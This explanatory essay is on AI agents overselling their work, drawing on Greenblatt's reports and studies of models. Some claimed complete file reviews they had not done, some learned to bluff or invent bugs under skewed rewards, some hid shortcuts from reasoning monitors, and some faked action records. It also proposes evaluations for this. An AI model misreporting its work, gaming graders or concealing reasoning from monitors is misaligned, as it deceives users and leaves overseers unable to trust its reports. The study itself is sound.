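In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. They did this mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for software to check, and less on ordinary programming.

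In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job while it works on another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

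Greenblatt found that the models usually answered honestly when asked directly, so an evaluator should ask for a probability instead of inferring one from a report. But a pointed question can also make the answer too pessimistic. When Greenblatt asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes took this as a hint that there was one, and once kept asking where a nonexistent issue was.

Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work. The explanation has four steps.

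1. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever the grader scores highly.
2. On a hard-to-check task, the grader can't fully tell whether the work is complete, so the score depends partly on how the work looks and what the model reports.
3. An attempt that silently skips the hardest part can score higher than one that tries it and visibly fails.
4. The habit carries over to users' tasks that look similarly hard to check.

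Greenblatt calls the result "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general drive to appear to have done well. He thinks it is probably a collection of habits that scored well in training rather than a plan to deceive. The main evidence for the third step is that the models tended to skip the parts of a task that were harder to do and harder to check. Greenblatt couldn't see the training itself and presents this step as a tentative guess.

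Having a second AI review the work helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. Runs in which the first model cheated could look better than honest runs while achieving less. If worse work gets higher scores, an evaluator can't correct the scores by lowering all of them.

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts assume tasks as demanding for the new models as Greenblatt's were for the old ones. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and software can't resolve the disagreement. Many target claims are about such tasks.

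This evidence comes mostly from one person, whose use was not typical. Greenblatt ran agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they could do, and acknowledges that this makes the problems more common and more visible. Some users reported less overselling from OpenAI's Codex. Some of the failures may also have come from the agents' lack of skill.

The hard-easy effect is a simpler explanation for why overselling was worse on hard-to-check tasks, since those tasks were often harder too.

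### Measurements on newer models

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked each of 12 newer models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how it had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers then checked the record of the model's actions to see which files it had read. They counted a file as read if the model had seen even one line unique to it.

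Agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those runs.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
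| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and read something from every file in 366. Even if all 366 claimed a complete review, only 47% of such claims would have been true. The false claims also concealed failures, since the agents that made them missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

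OpenAI has tried to train models out of this behaviour. After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, the company gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the training taught models to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have skipped a tedious part of a task they could have completed.

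Chance may also affect how honest a model is about failure. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studied models whose training did not reward them for disclosing failure. Runs that shared their early training could still diverge later in how the models reported failures. If chance does have this effect, an evaluator who tests one version learns less about the next, even if the developer trains both in the same way.

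The file-review results can't show whether Greenblatt's forecasts are right, because the forecasts run to April 2027 and concern different tasks. Smyth and colleagues also designed their scenarios to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overselling. They didn't compare agents told that someone would check their work with agents told that nobody would, so the study shows that agents oversell but not that a lack of checking causes it.

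Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. One is Greenblatt's, that graders reward convincing reports. The other, which could hold even with good graders, is that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have always earned the same reward, so training could not have favoured one over the other. The difference would appear only when users set longer tasks.

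### Eliciting latent knowledge

That second explanation resembles "eliciting latent knowledge", a theoretical problem that the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021. The problem is how to train a model to report the information it has when its trainers have less information than it does.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge. The first reports the probability that a claim is true, and the second reports the probability that a checker would believe the claim after examining it. When the checker can find out the truth, these probabilities are equal, so the models give the same answer to every checkable question and differ only when the checker can be wrong. Training on checkable questions therefore can't favour either model, and measuring bias on those questions can't distinguish them.

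Suppose both models can tell that 40 of 100 patches contain a fault. A full set of tests would find all 40, but an ordinary review would find only 25.

| | Average estimate with full tests | Average estimate with only a review | Bias with full tests | Bias with only a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it knows | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Reports what the checker would believe | 60% | 75% | 0 | +15 points |

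The second model is biased toward optimism because reviewers miss real faults more often than they see faults that aren't there. Even a million additional fully tested patches wouldn't reveal this bias.

The argument shows only that answers to checkable questions can't rule out that real models are of the second kind. Real checkers also make mistakes, so an evaluator who knows about a particular mistake could use it to tell the two kinds of model apart.

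### Training a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, showed how a gap in checking can teach a model to give an answer it could know to be false. In one of their settings, a model inspects a short program and answers either "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, which software can confirm. Tests can't prove a program correct, so the reward pays a fixed amount *b* for every "correct". It pays *r* for a confirmed bug. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability *p*, looking for one earns *pr* on average. On a buggy program, the model therefore does better by bluffing whenever

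*pr* < *b*.

The researchers trained small models on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics at different values of the ratio *pr*/*b*. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model nearly always bluffing. Honest answers fell to 3% or less on the logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.8.

Just below 1, the result depended on whether the model could raise its reward by improving. At 0.95, honesty on the puzzles fell and then recovered in all four runs where software checked the honest answers. It recovered because training made those answers valid more often. Four other runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Improving didn't raise the reward in these runs, and honesty collapsed in all four.

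A developer can't solve this just by rewarding bad news more. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models learned to report bugs that weren't there. Before this training they called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct, and afterwards only 45% and 52%. So unequal checking can produce pessimism as well as optimism, depending on which answer is rewarded too much.

The models that learned to bluff on the puzzles still had information about the right answers. Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In ten collapsed models, it still separated the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the activations had shifted, so the probe was no longer calibrated. With its original cutoff, it gave the wrong answer on 55–98% of the puzzles where the model was tempted to bluff. To reset the cutoff, an evaluator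 would need examples with known answers, which don't exist for a target claim.

The experiment used small models that gave verdicts instead of probabilities, and the researchers deliberately built the flaw into the reward. The results are good evidence that the mechanism can work, but they don't show how often the mechanism operates in the training of leading models.

### Penalties on visible signs

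If a developer penalises the signs that a model is overselling, the model may learn to hide those signs and keep overselling. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

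During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

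Anyone who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) adds that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet. Anthropic has also trained on written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning may then cause people to take deliberate misbehaviour for an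 honest mistake.

Google's result is about written reasoning, but training on stated probabilities could have a similar effect. A developer who finds a bias of +20 points on checkable questions and trains it away might produce a model that is calibrated on those questions but just as optimistic elsewhere. The evidence so far suggests that the correction partly carries over, since the copy of Qwen3-8B trained to state accurate confidence in mathematics lost nearly all of its bias there and about half of its bias on factual questions.

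Smyth and colleagues cite a study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment on chat-style tests but not on agent tasks.

### Changing only whether the model expects a check

Checkable and uncheckable tasks usually also differ in subject, length and difficulty, so comparing them can't show that checking itself matters. A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only whether the model expects its answer to be checked.

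*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) ran a similar test. The researchers put hints into questions and recorded whether models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. Models that knew someone was monitoring their reasoning mentioned them in 21.8% of trials, compared with 20.7% otherwise. With about 1,900 trials in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −1.5 to +3.7 points, so a large effect is unlikely.

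When the researchers asked afterwards, the models confirmed having seen the hint 99.4% of the time. A bias toward answering yes may have raised that figure, but the result fits Greenblatt's observation that models often admit things when asked directly that they hadn't volunteered.

However, telling a model that someone will read its reasoning gives it no reason to think that its answer will be checked against the truth. Smyth and colleagues mention a study by Axel Højmark and others (2026) that is closer to the mechanism Greenblatt describes. It suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest.

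Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for stated probabilities, although it would be cheap. An evaluator could take 100 finished patches and, in separate conversations, ask the model twice for the chance that each one works. One prompt would state that a full set of hidden tests will score the estimate, and the other that nobody will be able to test the patch. The signed error is *p* − *o* both times, and the outcome *o* is the same, so

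difference in bias = average of (*p* when the model expects no check − *p* when it expects one).

Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the patch's outcome, its difficulty, and any yes-bias that is the same in both conversations. If this difference is typically 15 points above or below its average, 100 patches would be enough to measure the average to within about 3 points either way. A signed bias measured on the same number of patches is uncertain by about 9 points.

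Because the outcomes cancel, the evaluator could also run this test on a target claim. If a model gives its plan a 95% chance of being safe when told that nobody will check it, and 80% when told that a team of experts will spend a year checking it, then its answer depends on whether it expects a check. The 80% could still be too high. The test also fails if the model doesn't believe the prompt, which is likely for plans that obviously nobody can check.

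Finding no difference would not show that the model is accurate, because a model that tries hard and honestly misjudges its plan will give the same wrong answer both times.

### Questions with hidden answers

An evaluator can also ask questions that look uncheckable to the model but whose answers the evaluator knows. In the file reviews, for example, the agents' reports looked like ordinary summaries, but the records showed what the agents had read. This works only if agents can't alter the records. Smyth and colleagues describe a hacking incident in which OpenAI agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked actions.

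Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs suggests testing models on unpublished research, among other tests for harder kinds of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have unpublished conceptual work, and an evaluator could see whether a model reproduces or improves on it. If the model also stated how likely each of its conclusions was to hold up, the evaluator could measure the model's bias on questions much like the ones that matter. But there may be too few such results for a precise estimate, and the researchers' own answers may be wrong.

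Another test uses a field that people have already explored, such as string theory. Developers would keep the field's later results out of the training data and have the model work forward from an early stage. Experts could then compare the model's claims with those results. This would show whether the model oversells its long, open-ended research, which a quiz can't test. It would be expensive, though, and removing every trace of the results might require training a separate model, whose bias could differ from that of the model in use.

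Forecasting is easier to score. Developers could leave it out of training and then ask the model for forecasts. Accurate forecasts would be evidence that good judgement had spread to a task where nobody had rewarded it. But a forecast still looks like something someone will check, so this test tells us more about how the model behaves on tasks it wasn't trained on than about how it behaves when it expects no one to check.

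The most direct test of the grading explanation varies the quality of oversight. Developers would train several copies of a model, each with a different grader. A weak grader might have ten minutes per task and a strong one ten hours. Evaluators would score all the copies against the best answers available. Suppose the bias is +5 points with the strong grader, +12 with a middling one and +25 with the weak one. That would be good evidence that poor grading causes the optimism, and the trend would suggest how much optimism to expect on work that even the strong grader can't assess reliably. If the bias hardly changed, the developers could worry less about this mechanism. Either conclusion requires extrapolating beyond the best available grader, and Greenblatt expects real measurements to be much messier than a clean curve.

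Developers would also need to hold back some of these tests. If they adjust the training until a model passes one set, they need a different set to tell whether the model has improved more generally.

To test whether the model can tell which questions will be checked, an evaluator could mix the hidden-answer questions with ones nobody can answer and ask the model to guess which are which. If it does no better than chance, it probably can't treat the two kinds differently, although it could be hiding that it can tell them apart.

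That possibility matters because models increasingly reason about feedback and oversight. OpenAI reports this in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, argues that today's models mostly seek good grades and aren't pursuing a hidden long-term goal. But he adds that a model with such a goal could behave in exactly the same way. Disguised questions might expose a model that seeks grades, because it has no reason to be careful when it expects no grade, but a model hiding a goal would have reason to be careful whenever a test was possible.

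### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is accurate everywhere, a 30% chance that it is optimistic everywhere, and a 30% chance that it is optimistic only where nobody can check. Before any test, the evaluator therefore thinks there is a 60% chance that the model's target claim is too optimistic.

If the evaluator finds a clear optimism bias on checkable questions, only the model that is optimistic everywhere fits that result, so the target claim is almost certainly too optimistic. In practice the conclusion would be less certain, because some biases are limited to one subject or arise because the questions are hard. The bias is still a strong warning. If the evaluator also believes that models are at least as optimistic where nobody can check, it supports the one-sided bounds in the previous section.

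Finding no bias rules out only a model that is optimistic everywhere. The chance that the target claim is too optimistic falls from 60% to 30/70, or 43%. Adding more questions the model can tell will be checked won't lower it further, but disguised questions could. If they catch half of the models that are optimistic only where nobody can check, the chance falls to 15/55, or 27%, for a model that passes them too.

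A clean result is even weaker evidence after a developer has trained against the measurement. Suppose the training makes half of the models that were optimistic everywhere accurate, and teaches the other half to be optimistic only where nobody can check. Every model now passes on the checkable questions, but 45% of them are still too optimistic about the target claim.
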